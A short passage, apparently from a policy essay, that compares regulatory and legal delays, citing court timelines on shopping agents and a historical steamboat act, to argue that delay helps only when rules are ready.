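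Even the longest delay in the table, five months, is shorter than the nine months American courts took to reach a first appeal ruling on shopping agents. Such a delay would help most if legislators already had rules ready to bring into force. Time alone is not enough, since Congress took 14 years to replace its weak first steamboat act.
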